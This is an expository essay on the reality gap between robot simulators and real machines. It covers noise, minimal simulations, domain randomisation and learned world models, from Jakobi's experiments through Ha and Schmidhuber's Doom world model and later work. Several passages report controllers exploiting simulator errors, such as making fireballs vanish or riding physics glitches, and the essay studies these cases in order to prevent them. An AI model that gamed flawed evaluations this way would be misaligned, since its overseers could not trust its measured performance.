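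The gantry had mechanical faults, so the base set needed more variation. The mirror was slightly warped and set at the wrong angle, the rollers slid instead of rolling, and the drive belts were loose. The robot often stopped halfway through a run. Jakobi had the program vary the simulation at the start of each trial rather than try to measure these faults. It shifted the camera's view by 1 to 8 degrees vertically and up to 3 degrees horizontally, moved the corners of the shapes sideways by up to 5 cm, and changed the robot's momentum and wheel speeds. Some of the simulated robots were therefore as misaligned and erratic as the real one.

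Each controller had eight trials, two from each of four starting positions, with the triangle first on the left and then on the right. A successful network emerged after nearly 6,000 generations, or about twelve hours of computing. It made the robot turn clockwise on the spot until the triangle came into view. The robot then drove towards the triangle, correcting its course on the way. When the square came into view, the robot turned faster until it was past the square.

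Jakobi tested this network 200 times on the real gantry under the flashing lights. It reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right, and in 97 of 100 with it on the left. One failure happened while he was polishing the rails and his body blocked the lamps. Another had no obvious cause. In the other three, the robot missed the triangle on its first turn, had to go round again and ran out of time.

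This result is much better than the earlier 80%, and the lighting was harsher. But Jakobi had also changed the design of the neural network and the way it sampled the camera image, so the improvement may not be due to the simulator alone. The comparison still shows that a controller can cope with lighting its simulator never modelled, if it relies on a fact that remains true in that lighting.

### Modelling only successful walking

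In *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), Jakobi applied the method to a 30 cm robot with eight legs and sixteen motors. The robot had to walk around, turn away from objects that its infrared sensors detected, and back away from anything that touched its bumpers. Simulating such a robot in full is very difficult because its legs may collide, push against each other or drag the body along the ground, often with unpredictable results.

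None of this happens when the robot walks properly, so Jakobi left it out. His simulator matched reality only for controllers that kept the body off the ground, moved the supporting legs on each side in the same direction and lifted the other legs high. For any other behaviour, its predictions were badly wrong. He considered this harmless because a controller that performed the task would never put the robot in those situations.

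The model calculated the speed of each side of the robot by adding up the forward or backward movements of the legs on that side, each multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The lower the leg, the larger its weight. In Jakobi's example, two legs on one side are low, with a weight of 0.8, and push the robot forwards by 0.1 units each. The other two are high, with a weight of 0.2, and swing the opposite way by the same amount. Each pushing leg therefore adds 0.08 to the speed of that side and each swinging leg subtracts 0.02, which gives a total of 0.12.

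This is physically wrong, since a leg in the air can't push the robot in either direction. But the error disappears when the robot walks well. The sum reaches its highest value, 0.2, when the pushing legs are fully down and the swinging legs are fully raised, and then the swinging legs contribute nothing. The fitness score also included small penalties for losing balance and for dragging the body. Jakobi designed the simulator so that the search would lead controllers towards its accurate part.

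He also simplified the task by testing four responses separately: walking forwards when nothing was near, turning right, turning left, and backing up. In each phase the program set the sensors to the appropriate values, so it didn't need to simulate a cluttered room.

Successful controllers evolved in practically every run, in about fourteen hours. They gave the real robot a recognisable walk, and it turned and reversed when it should. Jakobi described the transfer as perfect, but he did not say how many trials he ran on the real robot. The robot had no sensors to record its leg movements, and he called his report of success a "bald statement of fact".

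This experiment supports using a small base set more than it supports adding noise. The order of the four phases was random, but Jakobi did not vary the model of walking. He found that it was close enough to reality, and that the sensor model was too simple to contain anything else a controller could exploit. The simulator was safe because its worst errors did not reward bad behaviour. If it had credited a dragging or tangled robot with great speed, the search would probably have found that behaviour and the controller would have failed on the real machine.

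### The same task with and without noise

Jakobi did not report results for controllers evolved in his T-maze and gantry simulators without the random variation. His results show that his controllers transferred, but not how much the variation contributed. Other successes with minimal simulations do not show this either. One example is a football-playing Khepera that Tom Smith evolved in 1997, which Meyer and colleagues describe in their survey.

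Seth used a minimal simulation to evolve controllers for a Khepera robot that had to explore a walled arena and return regularly to a charging area, marked by black paint on the floor and a light in the corner. One version of the simulator had high noise both within and between trials. Sensor readings and movements varied at every time step, while the sizes of the arena and charging area, the light sensors' field of view and the noise levels varied between trials. The other version had very little noise within trials and no variation between them.

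Controllers from the noisy simulator consistently worked on real Kheperas without adjustment. Those from the quiet simulator scored just as well in simulation but did not work well on the real robots.

Seth also tested six controllers from each version in altered simulated arenas to find out what they relied on. When he removed the light, robots from the noisy simulator soon began to circle as though looking for it. When he removed the black paint, they went to where the charging area should have been and stayed nearby. Robots from the quiet simulator carried on as before, driving in straight lines and turning at the walls. In a predictable arena, this happened to take them through the charging area often enough. Their strategy was much like that of the 1995 controller that circled a room by making exact ninety-degree turns. Varying the arena and the robot's movements made such fixed routes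 unreliable, and the controllers that evolved used the light instead.

Because Seth changed both kinds of noise at once, his experiment can't show which of them mattered. He intended within-trial noise to make controllers robust to errors in the base set, and between-trial variation to stop them using implementation aspects, whereas Jakobi used between-trial variation for both purposes.

### Costs and conditions

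In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) wrote that reliably successful controllers "will almost certainly transfer into reality" if the simulator includes the right amount of variation. The claim depends heavily on this condition. If a controller fails on the real robot, a defender of the method can always reply that the designer varied too little or overlooked something. Jakobi's guidance was to base the amount of variation on the designer's estimate of the simulator's errors. He called his guidelines very general and said they did not guarantee success every time.

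Jakobi thought the hardest part of making implementation aspects unreliable was finding them. A designer who knows that wall pixels read between 0 and 13, for example, still has to decide which values the simulator will return. It could return 7 every time, or spread the values evenly across the range. Either choice introduces a pattern that the real arena may not have, even though the range is accurate. If the designer doesn't notice the choice, the pattern will be the same in every trial and the controller can exploit it.

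The base set can also be too small. Each interaction that the designer moves out of the base set saves modelling work but removes something that controllers could have used. Jakobi warned that designers who are too keen on fast simulators may leave out so much that the task becomes impossible.

Even a sufficient base set rules out some good solutions. Evolution on a real robot can use any feature of the environment, including ones nobody has thought of, whereas a minimal simulation lets controllers rely only on features its designer has chosen. Jakobi also saw an advantage in this restriction. He retold a well-known story about a military neural network meant to recognise tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks had been taken in the morning and all those without in the afternoon, so the network could tell them apart by the lighting. A minimal simulation with randomised lighting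 would make that shortcut useless.

Too much variation is also a problem, because it can stop the search from finding anything that works. For the gantry, Jakobi began with the neural networks and search procedure from the earlier experiments on the real robot, so that he could compare results directly. Repeated runs produced no reliable controller. A controller had to handle many sets of mechanical faults in the simulator, whereas the real gantry has only one. Jakobi concluded that these networks probably couldn't cope with so much uncertainty, and replaced them with a different design.

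A cruder model therefore needs more variation to cover its errors, which requires more capable controllers and a more capable search. Jakobi argued that a very inaccurate simulator is more likely to produce no controllers at all than to produce worse ones. For an engineer this is the better failure, because it is obvious before anyone puts a controller on a robot. But this protects only against errors that the designer has covered with variation. An error that stays the same in every trial does not make the search harder, and may make it easier.

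In reply to Matarić and Cliff's objection, Jakobi argued that the work a minimal simulation takes depends on the complexity of the base set, not on that of the robot or its behaviour. He imagined a longer version of the T-maze task, in which a robot passes a series of lights and then has to take the corresponding series of turns through a complicated maze. This behaviour would be very difficult to evolve, but the simulator would hardly need to change, since every stretch of the maze would still look like a corridor.

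Jakobi thought it too early to tell whether more advanced robots could also manage with simple base sets. He pointed to research on insects suggesting that complex behaviour often rests on simple interactions with the environment, and noted that strategies based on complex interactions can require too much computing to run in real time. The walking robot suited the method particularly well because successful walking was easy to recognise in advance and much easier to model than everything else the robot might do. Jakobi wrote that this may not be true of many other robots and tasks, and that modelling only successful behaviour may then be useless.

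## Has the method held up in later robot experiments?

Jakobi's robots could mostly recover from small errors. A Khepera that receives no commands stays where it is, and if it turns slightly too far, it can correct its course a moment later. Rockets, aircraft and chemical plants can be unstable, so a few poor commands may be enough to make them fail. In *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains* (2004), Gomez and Miikkulainen tested whether noise in the simulator helps with an unstable system by running the same task with and without noise. Their simulator was a forward model learned from data, so the study is an early test of noise in a learned model.

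### Balancing two poles in a learned model

The task was to balance two poles, one 1 m long and the other 10 cm, hinged to a cart on a 4.8 m track. The controller pushed the cart left or right 50 times per second with a force of up to 10 newtons. A trial ended when either pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart ran off the track. To succeed, a controller had to keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or about 33 minutes.

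Gomez and Miikkulainen used the standard equations for the system in place of a physical cart, and a neural network trained on 500 example movements as the simulator. They saved the network at five stages of its training to get simulators of different accuracy. The network predicted single steps very accurately, but when it ran on its own predictions it soon diverged from the equations.

They added noise in two ways. Sensor noise changed what the controller observed:

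next state = Φ(s, π(s + v)).

Trajectory noise changed what happened to the cart and poles:

next state = Φ(s, π(s)) + w.

Here s is the current state, π is the controller, Φ is the learned model, and v and w are random disturbances redrawn at every time step. Each evolved controller then had one noise-free trial on the equations that stood in for reality.

| Noise during evolution | Levels tested | Runs | Result after transfer |
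|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | All failed within 50 time steps |
| Sensor noise | 5%, 7% and 10% | 300 | Two successes |
| Trajectory noise | 0.5% to 1.2% | 800 | Up to 91% successful |

Without noise, every controller failed within one second, even with the most accurate model. Sensor noise delayed the failures but rarely prevented them. Transfer was most reliable with an accurate model and strong trajectory noise, and the 91% came from the most accurate model and the strongest noise. Each combination had twenty runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to nearly 100%.

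Sensor noise favoured controllers that quickly stopped the poles from swinging, because large swings are dangerous when readings of the poles' positions are noisy. But the equations responded to the same pushes differently from the model, so a controller that steadied the poles in the model could topple them after transfer. Trajectory noise repeatedly knocked the poles off the path that the model predicted, so the controllers had to evolve ways to recover. After transfer, their poles also left the predicted path within about 50 steps, but the controllers kept them up.

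Gomez and Miikkulainen explain this with an envelope of possible paths. The real next state equals the model's prediction plus some error. If that error is always smaller than the largest disturbance the noise can add, the noise could in principle have produced any path that the real system takes. They argue that 100,000 noisy steps sample these paths fairly densely.

The weakness in this argument is that a possible path may still be extremely unlikely. A model error is usually the same whenever the same situation recurs, but the noise was independent at every step. If the model underestimates how fast a pole falls for fifty steps in a row, noise that is equally likely to push either way has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of pushing towards the true speed every time. So the controllers had probably never practised against such an error, and must have learned to recover more generally.

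Further tests support this. Among controllers that had transferred, those evolved with more noise generally coped better with new starting positions and sudden pushes. Those evolved with at least 0.6% noise tolerated a short pole up to 57% longer on average than the one they had evolved with, although the simulator had never varied its length.

The noise that worked varied within each trial but had the same statistics in every trial. Jakobi had warned that controllers might come to rely on such noise, as the light seeker in the 1995 study did. A pole balancer has much less to gain from random disturbances, since they mostly make its task harder. Jakobi's warning therefore seems to matter most where noise can help the controller perform its task.

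### One noise level for two problems

Engineers add noise both because real robots behave inconsistently and because simulators make consistent errors, but the right amount for one problem may be wrong for the other. Suppose a robot's turns vary by two degrees between attempts, while the simulator always overestimates them by ten. Noise that matches the robot's variation will rarely produce a turn as small as the real ones, and noise large enough to do so will make the simulated robot much more erratic than the real one.

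Du Plessis, Phillips and Pretorius (2022), in *Revisiting the Use of Noise in Evolutionary Robotics*, measured the two effects separately on a robot navigating a maze. Noise clearly improved transfer to the real robot, though the benefit was limited under some conditions. The best noise level could depend on whether the problem was inconsistent behaviour or simulator error.

This may help explain why doubled noise did worse than realistic noise in the 1995 Khepera study. Jakobi and colleagues had measured how much the real robot's responses varied, but they could not infer from that how much variation the simulator's consistent errors required.

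Finding the right noise level by experiment can use up much of the time that simulation was meant to save. Woodford (2016), in *Concurrent Controller and Simulator Neural Network Development in the Evolutionary Robotics Process*, notes that it often takes many tests on the real robot and a lot of manual tuning. Woodford also criticises minimal simulations because identifying which parts of the system matter may take specialist knowledge.

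### Neural networks as simulators of real robots

Christiaan Pretorius, Mathys du Plessis and colleagues in South Africa evolved controllers for physical robots in learned simulators. *Damage recovery for robot controllers and simulators evolved using Bootstrapped Neuro-Simulation* (Leonard, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to train neural networks on recordings of how a real robot responds to random commands.

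For a wheeled Khepera III, two networks predicted the change in the robot's position, one for each axis, and a third predicted the change in its direction. Each network received the previous and current speeds of both wheels and the duration of the command. Nobody had to write equations for friction or momentum. In a 2014 comparison that Leonard cites, such simulators performed about as well as physics simulators and ran orders of magnitude faster than those of similar accuracy.

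On real robots, controllers evolved in these simulators steered a wheeled robot around a forbidden zone, drove one towards a light, and kept a robot balanced like an inverted pendulum. Controllers for a snake-like robot transferred "reasonably", in Leonard's words. *Complex Morphology Neural Network Simulation in Evolutionary Robotics* (2019) later compared simulator networks and ways of evolving controllers for such a robot, and concluded that the approach was viable despite the robot's complexity. These results show that controllers can transfer from a learned model to a physical machine, but not how much noise contributes.

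Neural networks tolerate noisy training data well, but a simulator built from one can lose the noise. If a robot given the same command sometimes turns 85 degrees and sometimes 95, a network trained to minimise its prediction error will tend to predict 90. Unless the designer adds variation back in, the simulated robot will turn exactly 90 degrees every time. The 1995 obstacle-avoiding controller exploited this kind of regularity.

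Some of the controllers were also open-loop, meaning they carried out a fixed series of commands without using sensors. Noise may favour command sequences that are less sensitive to small errors, but an open-loop controller can't learn to notice an error and correct it. Jakobi's argument that controllers could tolerate a crude simulator relied largely on such corrections.

A designer can also vary a learned simulator by training several models. *Nonlinear dynamics modelling for controller evolution* (2007) compared several modelling techniques for evolving controllers that race a radio-controlled toy car around a randomised track. Woodford cites research from the same project for the idea that using several simulators can reduce exploitation. This is a form of between-trial variation, since a controller gains little from one model's error if the other models don't share it.

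### Measuring transfer on the real robot

Noise lets a designer guard against errors in the simulator without finding them. Other researchers used a few tests on the real robot to find out which controllers they could trust.

*Crossing the Reality Gap*, by Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, describes a four-legged robot that walked much further in simulation than in reality. Leonard reproduces a graph from their work in which simulated performance kept improving as evolution went on, while real performance got worse. The researchers concluded that the controllers with the best scores in simulation often relied on behaviour that the simulator modelled badly, so a high score and good transfer could conflict.

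Their solution, the transferability approach, searches for controllers with a high simulated score and a small predicted difference between simulated and real behaviour. From time to time, the researchers run a controller on the real robot and measure this difference. They fit a statistical model to the measurements to predict the difference for controllers they have not tested on the robot. The search keeps the controllers on the Pareto front, meaning those for which no other controller is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

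The approach found effective controllers for the four-legged robot, and for a wheeled robot in a navigation task, with only about ten real experiments each. The designer does not have to know what is wrong with the simulator or how large its errors are. But ten experiments provide little data for predicting how well thousands of controllers will transfer, and the search may exploit errors in those predictions too.

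The approach can also handle errors that ordinary noise would miss. Leonard describes how Koos, Antoine Cully and Mouret extended it to damaged robots by treating the simulator of the intact robot as an inaccurate simulator of the damaged one. They measured transferability from the difference between the simulated and real scores, |f_s − f_r|. If a six-legged robot breaks a leg, a gait that relies on that leg will show a large difference, while a gait that barely uses it will transfer well. Small random changes to the simulated motors would not represent a broken leg, so a designer using Jakobi's method would have had to think of broken legs in advance and include them in the variation.

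Woodford used tests on the real robot to improve the simulator instead. In a method called bootstrapped neuro-simulation, evolution starts with an untrained neural-network simulator and random controllers. The program regularly runs a promising controller on the robot and trains the simulator on the resulting data. If the controller has exploited an error in the simulator, the new data come from the situation in which the simulator was wrong.

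The method produced working navigation controllers for a wheeled robot after as few as fifteen real tests. For the snake-like robot, Woodford shows paths recorded after 19 to 31 tests on one task and 42 to 53 on another. According to Leonard, simulators trained this way are less general than those trained on random commands, because they are trained mainly on behaviours useful for the task. An engineer may have to collect new data to develop a controller for a different task.

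Researchers at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) made the search itself less able to exploit errors. In ULB's press release *Neuro-evolutionary Robotics*, they recommend reducing the "power" of the design method. Their method, Chocolate, can produce only a limited range of behaviours. It does worse in simulation than a more flexible search because it can't exploit every feature of the simulator, but its controllers are more general. This fits the optimizer's curse, which is weaker when there are fewer options. The drawback is that the best real-world solution may lie outside the permitted range.

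### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement-learning researchers began using random variation on a much larger scale in the 2010s. In domain randomisation, they train one controller across thousands or millions of simulated environments with different settings. They may vary colours, textures, lighting and camera position for tasks that use a camera, and masses, friction, motor strength and delays for tasks that depend on physical contact.

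In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to locate objects. They trained it only on simulated images with random textures, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 cm, accurately enough for a robot arm to pick them up. The simulated images did not look realistic, but their varied textures forced the network to rely on shape and position, much as Jakobi's random brightness values had forced the gantry controller to ignore the lighting.

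*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) compared controllers for a robot arm that had to push a puck to a target, some trained with randomised physics and some without. A neural network without memory failed in all ten of its trials on the real arm when trained without randomisation, but succeeded in about two-thirds of its trials when trained with it. A network with memory, also trained with randomised physics, succeeded in almost 90%. There were few real trials, but the difference between no successes and two-thirds is hard to attribute to chance.

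Domain randomisation usually starts from a more complete simulator than Jakobi's, since many engineers take an existing physics simulator and vary its settings. Anything outside those settings stays the same in every version. Leonard retells a case in which a simulated creature exploited the simulator's large time steps. Its body could sink into the ground between steps, and the program then pushed it out with great force. The creature used this energy to vibrate its way forward. Varying its weight or the friction of the ground might make the trick less reliable, but would not remove the fault that caused it. The designer would first have to suspect the time step, then vary or shorten it.

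The designer also has to choose how far each setting should vary. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) automated part of this choice. Training began with a single value for each setting. In some trials, the program moved one setting to the edge of its current range and recorded the controller's performance. It widened the range if average performance there was above an upper threshold and narrowed it if performance was below a lower one, so the variation increased as the controller improved.

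On the real hand, a controller trained with ranges set by people averaged about two successful moves per attempt. One trained with ranges set automatically averaged about four, and the best one averaged about 27. The best one solved the cube in 60% of attempts from easier starting positions but in only 20% from the hardest ones. Because it had also trained for much longer, its results don't show how much the wider ranges contributed.

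OpenAI's procedure automates part of Jakobi's advice on varying the base set by keeping the variation within what the controller can handle. But it measures this by performance in simulation, which does not show how much variation the real robot requires. People still choose which settings to vary.

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which the method should succeed. They treat the simulator as a family of environments, one for each combination of settings, and assume that the real environment is one of them. Under some further conditions, they prove that a controller trained across the family, without any real data, can perform almost as well in the real environment as the best possible controller. Memory is important to this result because it lets a controller adapt to the environment it is in. The assumption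 that the real environment belongs to the family is demanding because it excludes any error that all versions of the simulator share.

Even if the ranges include the real values, varying the parameters can reduce performance. Suppose that a robot with a long stride covers 10 m on firm ground but only 2 m on slippery ground, while one with a short stride covers 7 m on both. If half the simulated trials use each surface, the long stride averages 6 m and the search selects the short one. If the real floor is always firm, the robot then covers 3 m less than it would have with the long stride. An engineer who had measured the floor could have chosen the long stride.

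*ASAP* (He et al., 2025) argues that system identification, which means measuring the real system to set the simulator's values, can take laborious tuning, and that domain randomisation can produce overly cautious controllers. To make a humanoid robot perform agile movements, the researchers first trained controllers in simulation and recorded how the real robot moved when it used them. They then trained a model to correct the simulated actions so that the simulator matched the recordings more closely, and continued training the controllers in the corrected simulator. These controllers followed the intended movements more accurately than those trained with either system identification or domain randomisation.

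Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) call exposure to variable conditions "necessary to cross the reality gap". Results like these suggest that "necessary" is too strong, at least where engineers can correct the simulator with data from the real robot. Random variation is most useful when real tests are expensive or dangerous and engineers know roughly which properties are uncertain.

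## Does added noise work in a learned world model?

Domain randomisation varies a simulator's settings, such as friction or lighting. A learned world model has no such settings, only numerical weights that nobody chose individually, but engineers can still add noise to its predictions. This worked in Gomez and Miikkulainen's pole-balancing task, though their model only had to predict the movements of a cart and two poles. The best-known test with images is the 2018 experiment in which controllers made fireballs vanish from a learned copy of a video game.

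### A controller trained inside a model of Doom

The game was *Take Cover*, a scenario in VizDoom, a version of the shooter *Doom* for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the player can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 consecutive trials is above 750.

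Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, began by recording 10,000 trials of random play. They then built an agent from three parts:

- An image encoder, with about 4.4 million weights, compressed each frame of the game into 64 numbers. It learned to do this by reconstructing the original frames from the compressed ones.
- A world model, with about 1.7 million weights, predicted the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's action. It was a recurrent neural network, so it carried an internal memory, or hidden state, from one time step to the next. It also predicted whether the player would die.
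- A controller, with just 1,088 weights, multiplied each of its inputs by a weight and added up the results. The total determined whether the player moved left, moved right or stayed put.

For each of the 64 numbers, the world model predicted a probability distribution that mixed five bell curves (Gaussians), and the simulator drew a value from it. A mixture suits events that either happen or don't, such as a monster shooting, because a separate bell curve can represent each outcome. A single curve would have to cover both outcomes and everything in between.

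The controllers evolved entirely inside the world model, which ran on its own predictions. Each generation had 64 controllers, and each controller's fitness was its average survival time over 16 trials. Ha and Schmidhuber used the actual game only to collect the recordings and test the finished controllers. "Reality" in this experiment was therefore another computer program, as in most research on learned world models.

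In the early runs, the search produced controllers whose movements kept the monsters from ever firing during some trials. The player's movements could also make a fireball disappear as it began to form. Neither trick works in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber blamed the training data, which came from random play. A controller can easily reach states that random play never visits, and the model is often wrong there. They also noted that the controller could read the model's hidden state, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

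The experiment is old by the field's standards. Its networks had about six million weights in total, compared with two billion in Dreamer 4, a 2025 system described below.

### What temperature does

To make the model harder to exploit, Ha and Schmidhuber raised its temperature, a setting that makes the samples more or less random. Ha had used the same setting in an earlier neural network that draws sketches. If a mixture gives outcome k the probability pₖ, then at temperature τ the simulator uses

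pₖ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

instead, and multiplies the width of each bell curve by √τ. At a temperature of 1, the simulator samples exactly what the model predicts. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest outcome, and higher ones give unlikely outcomes more of a chance.

The next table gives an invented example with two outcomes, a fireball or no fireball. The model assigns a fireball a probability of 10% in the middle column and close to zero in the last column.

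| Temperature | Chance of a fireball if the model predicts 10% | Chance if the model predicts one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 in 3.5 billion | Practically zero |
| 0.50 | 1.2% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1.00 | 10% | 1 in a million |
| 1.15 | 12.9% | 6 in a million |
| 1.30 | 15.6% | 24 in a million |

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 trials in the actual game. The table gives average survival times, with standard deviations.

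| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers survived almost to the limit in the model but did no better than random play in the game. At 0.10, this happened because the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the player did. A fireball was never the most likely next event, so the simulator almost never produced one. Controllers could therefore survive without finding a clever exploit, and the search did not favour those that could dodge.

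A temperature of 1 corresponds roughly to the "observed" noise level in the 1995 Khepera study, since it reproduces the randomness that the model learned from the recordings. Most of the improvement came from restoring this randomness, with the score in the game rising by 672 between temperatures of 0.50 and 1.00. The score rose by another 224 between 1.00 and 1.15, then fell by 339 between 1.15 and 1.30. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against removing a model's randomness, but only one comparison supports adding more than the model learned.

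In that comparison, the controller trained at temperature 1.15 probably was better than the one trained at 1.00, since the gap of 224 is about three times its standard error with 100 trials each. But the table appears to report only one controller per temperature, and another run of the search might have produced a better or worse one. Ha and Schmidhuber also chose 1.15 because it did best in the game, so the optimizer's curse applies to its score.

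The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the game than in the model, the reverse of a reality gap. The extra randomness had made the model harder than the game by making fireballs less predictable and occasionally killing the agent for no visible reason. The controller trained at 1.30 scored lower on average but much more consistently, which Ha and Schmidhuber attribute to a less risky strategy.

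### The experiment by Jakobi's criteria

Temperature adds noise within each trial, with the same statistics in every trial, which is the kind of noise Jakobi warned about. This may not have mattered much in *Take Cover*, where, as in pole balancing, a controller has little to gain from random disturbances.

A more serious limitation is that raising the temperature only amplifies uncertainty already present in the model's predictions. Suppose the model gives a fireball a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a certain movement by the controller, when in the game it always survives. Raising the temperature to 1.15 increases that chance to six in a million. A controller that made the movement at every step would then fail to remove a fireball in only about one full-length trial in eighty, so it would lose almost nothing by relying on the trick. Higher temperatures did help in the actual experiment,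 which suggests that the model's predictions were at least somewhat uncertain about the fireballs that controllers had been removing.

The simulator's rule for deciding when the player died had no randomness of its own. According to an appendix to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, the conference version of the study, the simulated player died whenever the predicted probability of death was above 50%, and otherwise lived. Ha and Schmidhuber found this more stable than drawing deaths at random. But suppose the model predicts a 40% chance of death at each of five steps in a row. If those probabilities are right, a player should survive all five steps only about 8% of the time, yet the simulated player always survives. Jakobi would have called this cutoff an implementation aspect and varied it from trial to trial. Temperature affects deaths only indirectly, by changing the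 situations for which the model predicts them.

Nobody specified a base set either. A designer following Jakobi might have included the fireballs' paths and the player's movement in the base set, and randomised the walls and the number of monsters. The image encoder instead learned to reproduce whatever was in the frames. It captured the brick pattern on the side walls, which has no bearing on the task, but failed to reproduce the road tiles that determine the score in a car-racing game Ha and Schmidhuber also used. The Doom model could not keep track of the number of monsters. This introduced variation by accident rather than to cover a particular error.

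The controller's inputs also depart from the method, because 1,024 of the 1,088 come from the world model's hidden state. These inputs still exist after transfer, since the world model runs alongside the actual game and updates its hidden state from real frames. But they may follow different patterns when the frames are real, and nothing in the training prevents a controller from relying on patterns that occur only in simulation.

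Removing the hidden state from the inputs would make the controller perform worse. Controllers trained in the actual racing game averaged 906 points when they could read the hidden state and 632 when they saw only the encoded frame.

Jakobi relied on the designer's estimate of the simulator's errors, whereas Ha and Schmidhuber treated temperature as a setting to tune and could find the best value only by comparing scores in the actual game. If they had gone by scores in the model, they would have chosen 0.10, which was one of the two worst values in the actual game. Testing every value is easy in a game but not on a real robot.

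### Noise for the model and noise for the controller

Engineers can add noise while the world model learns from data, to make its predictions more reliable, or while the controller trains in the finished model, to make the remaining errors harder to exploit. Either may improve the controller's performance in the real environment, so an experiment that changes both at once can't show whether noise discouraged the controller from exploiting the model's errors.

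Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, ran several tests that separate the two. They repeated the Doom experiment without temperature and also trained controllers inside a model of the racing game. Their main source of randomness was dropout, which switches off a random selection of a neural network's units. Each selection gives a slightly different world model, so a controller can train in a huge number of models with little more computation than one would need.

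The table shows the scores in the actual racing game, averaged over 100 trials. Random driving scored −50 in this version, and an expert controller scored 885 in a nearly identical version.

| Noise while the model learned | Noise while the controller trained | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 399 ± 135 |
| None | Small random numbers added to the predicted state | 455 ± 171 |
| None | Large random numbers added to the predicted state | 147 ± 121 |
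| Dropout | None | −36 ± 19 |
| None | Dropout, redrawn at every step | −43 ± 52 |
| Dropout | Dropout, redrawn at every step | 625 ± 289 |
| Dropout | Dropout, redrawn for every trial | 601 ± 197 |

The first three rows are the cleanest test because they all use the same world model. A little noise helped modestly, raising the score by 56 points, about two and a half times the standard error. When the variance of the noise was a hundred times larger, the controller lost most of its score.

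Dropout had a much larger effect. When the model had learned with dropout, the controller scored −36 if dropout was switched off during its own training and 625 if it was left on. A more accurate model can't explain the gain, because dropout had made the model's predictions worse on new recordings of the racing game, and they got worse still with dropout on during the controller's training. Wellmer and Kwok conclude that controllers could easily exploit a single inaccurate model but found it harder to exploit many versions at once. They inferred this from the scores and did not examine the exploits themselves.

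Dropout worked only when the model had also been trained with it. In a model trained without dropout, switching off units seems to have damaged the simulation so badly that controllers no longer learned the right task. This is a practical obstacle to using Jakobi's method in learned models. The designer of a hand-built simulator can widen a corridor and know that it is still a corridor, but nobody knows in advance what a random change to a neural network will do.

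One possible reason dropout has a larger effect than temperature is that it alters the network that makes the predictions, so it can change even those the model makes with near certainty. It may not always do so, because every version comes from one network and one set of recordings. Wellmer and Kwok also trained two separate models on the same recordings and switched between them from trial to trial, but controllers scored 398, no better than with one.

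Wellmer and Kwok's results do not support Jakobi's preference for between-trial variation over within-trial noise. In the racing game, redrawing the dropout at every step worked about as well as redrawing it once per trial. In *Take Cover*, controllers scored 933 with dropout redrawn at every step, 786 with it redrawn once per trial, and 849 with a plain world model. They suggest that redrawing at every step worked better because it exposed controllers to over a thousand times as many versions of the model.

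The plain model's score of 849 is close to the 868 that Ha and Schmidhuber reported at a temperature of 1. But Wellmer and Kwok say in a footnote that they could not reproduce the temperature results, and they give no figures to show how far short they fell. The score of 1,092 at a temperature of 1.15 is therefore only weak evidence that raising the temperature above 1 helps in general.

### Randomness in current world models

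Researchers still build randomness into most world models, though usually for reasons other than stopping the controller from exploiting model errors. Earlier versions of Dreamer used a common design called the recurrent state space model. Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) explain in *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* that this model's state has a deterministic part, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a random part, which represents uncertainty about the environment. When the model runs as a simulator, it samples the random part anew at each step, so a controller trains on a range of possible futures, much as it would in the Doom model at a temperature of 1.

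This did not stop exploitation in Schiewer and colleagues' experiments. They trained two levels of world models and controllers, with the upper level planning in strides of eight time steps. In one task, an agent had to enter a circular target, which earned it one point and ended the trial. The upper controller approached the target efficiently but then often jittered around it or moved away. In its model, it sometimes collected the point several times without ending the trial, which is impossible in the real environment. The researchers think it was exploiting inaccuracies at the target's edge, where no real data could correct the model.

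They had also tried to make exploitation less likely by adding slight noise to the upper level's actions while the model learned, so that similar actions would lead to similar predictions. They expected this to reduce the problem but not remove it, and warned that too much noise could make the model less accurate.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, used randomness in a way much closer to Jakobi's. Controllers usually train in simulated trials of a fixed length, kept short because prediction errors accumulate. The cut-off is an artefact, since the real game continues, and a controller might learn behaviour that works only if the trial stops after 15 steps. Güzel and colleagues therefore drew the length of each trial at random, between 5 and 22 steps. Jakobi had varied the corridor length in his T-maze simulator in the same way.

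The researchers trained the world model first and then left it unchanged, so the comparison isolates the effect on the controller. On maze-game levels they had never encountered, controllers averaged 3.92 with fixed lengths and 4.62 with random ones. However, the researchers trained only three controllers for each method, and some of the gain may have come from more varied experience rather than from less exploitation of model errors. Choosing starting points from which the controller could still learn raised the average to 5.41, a slightly larger gain than that from random lengths.

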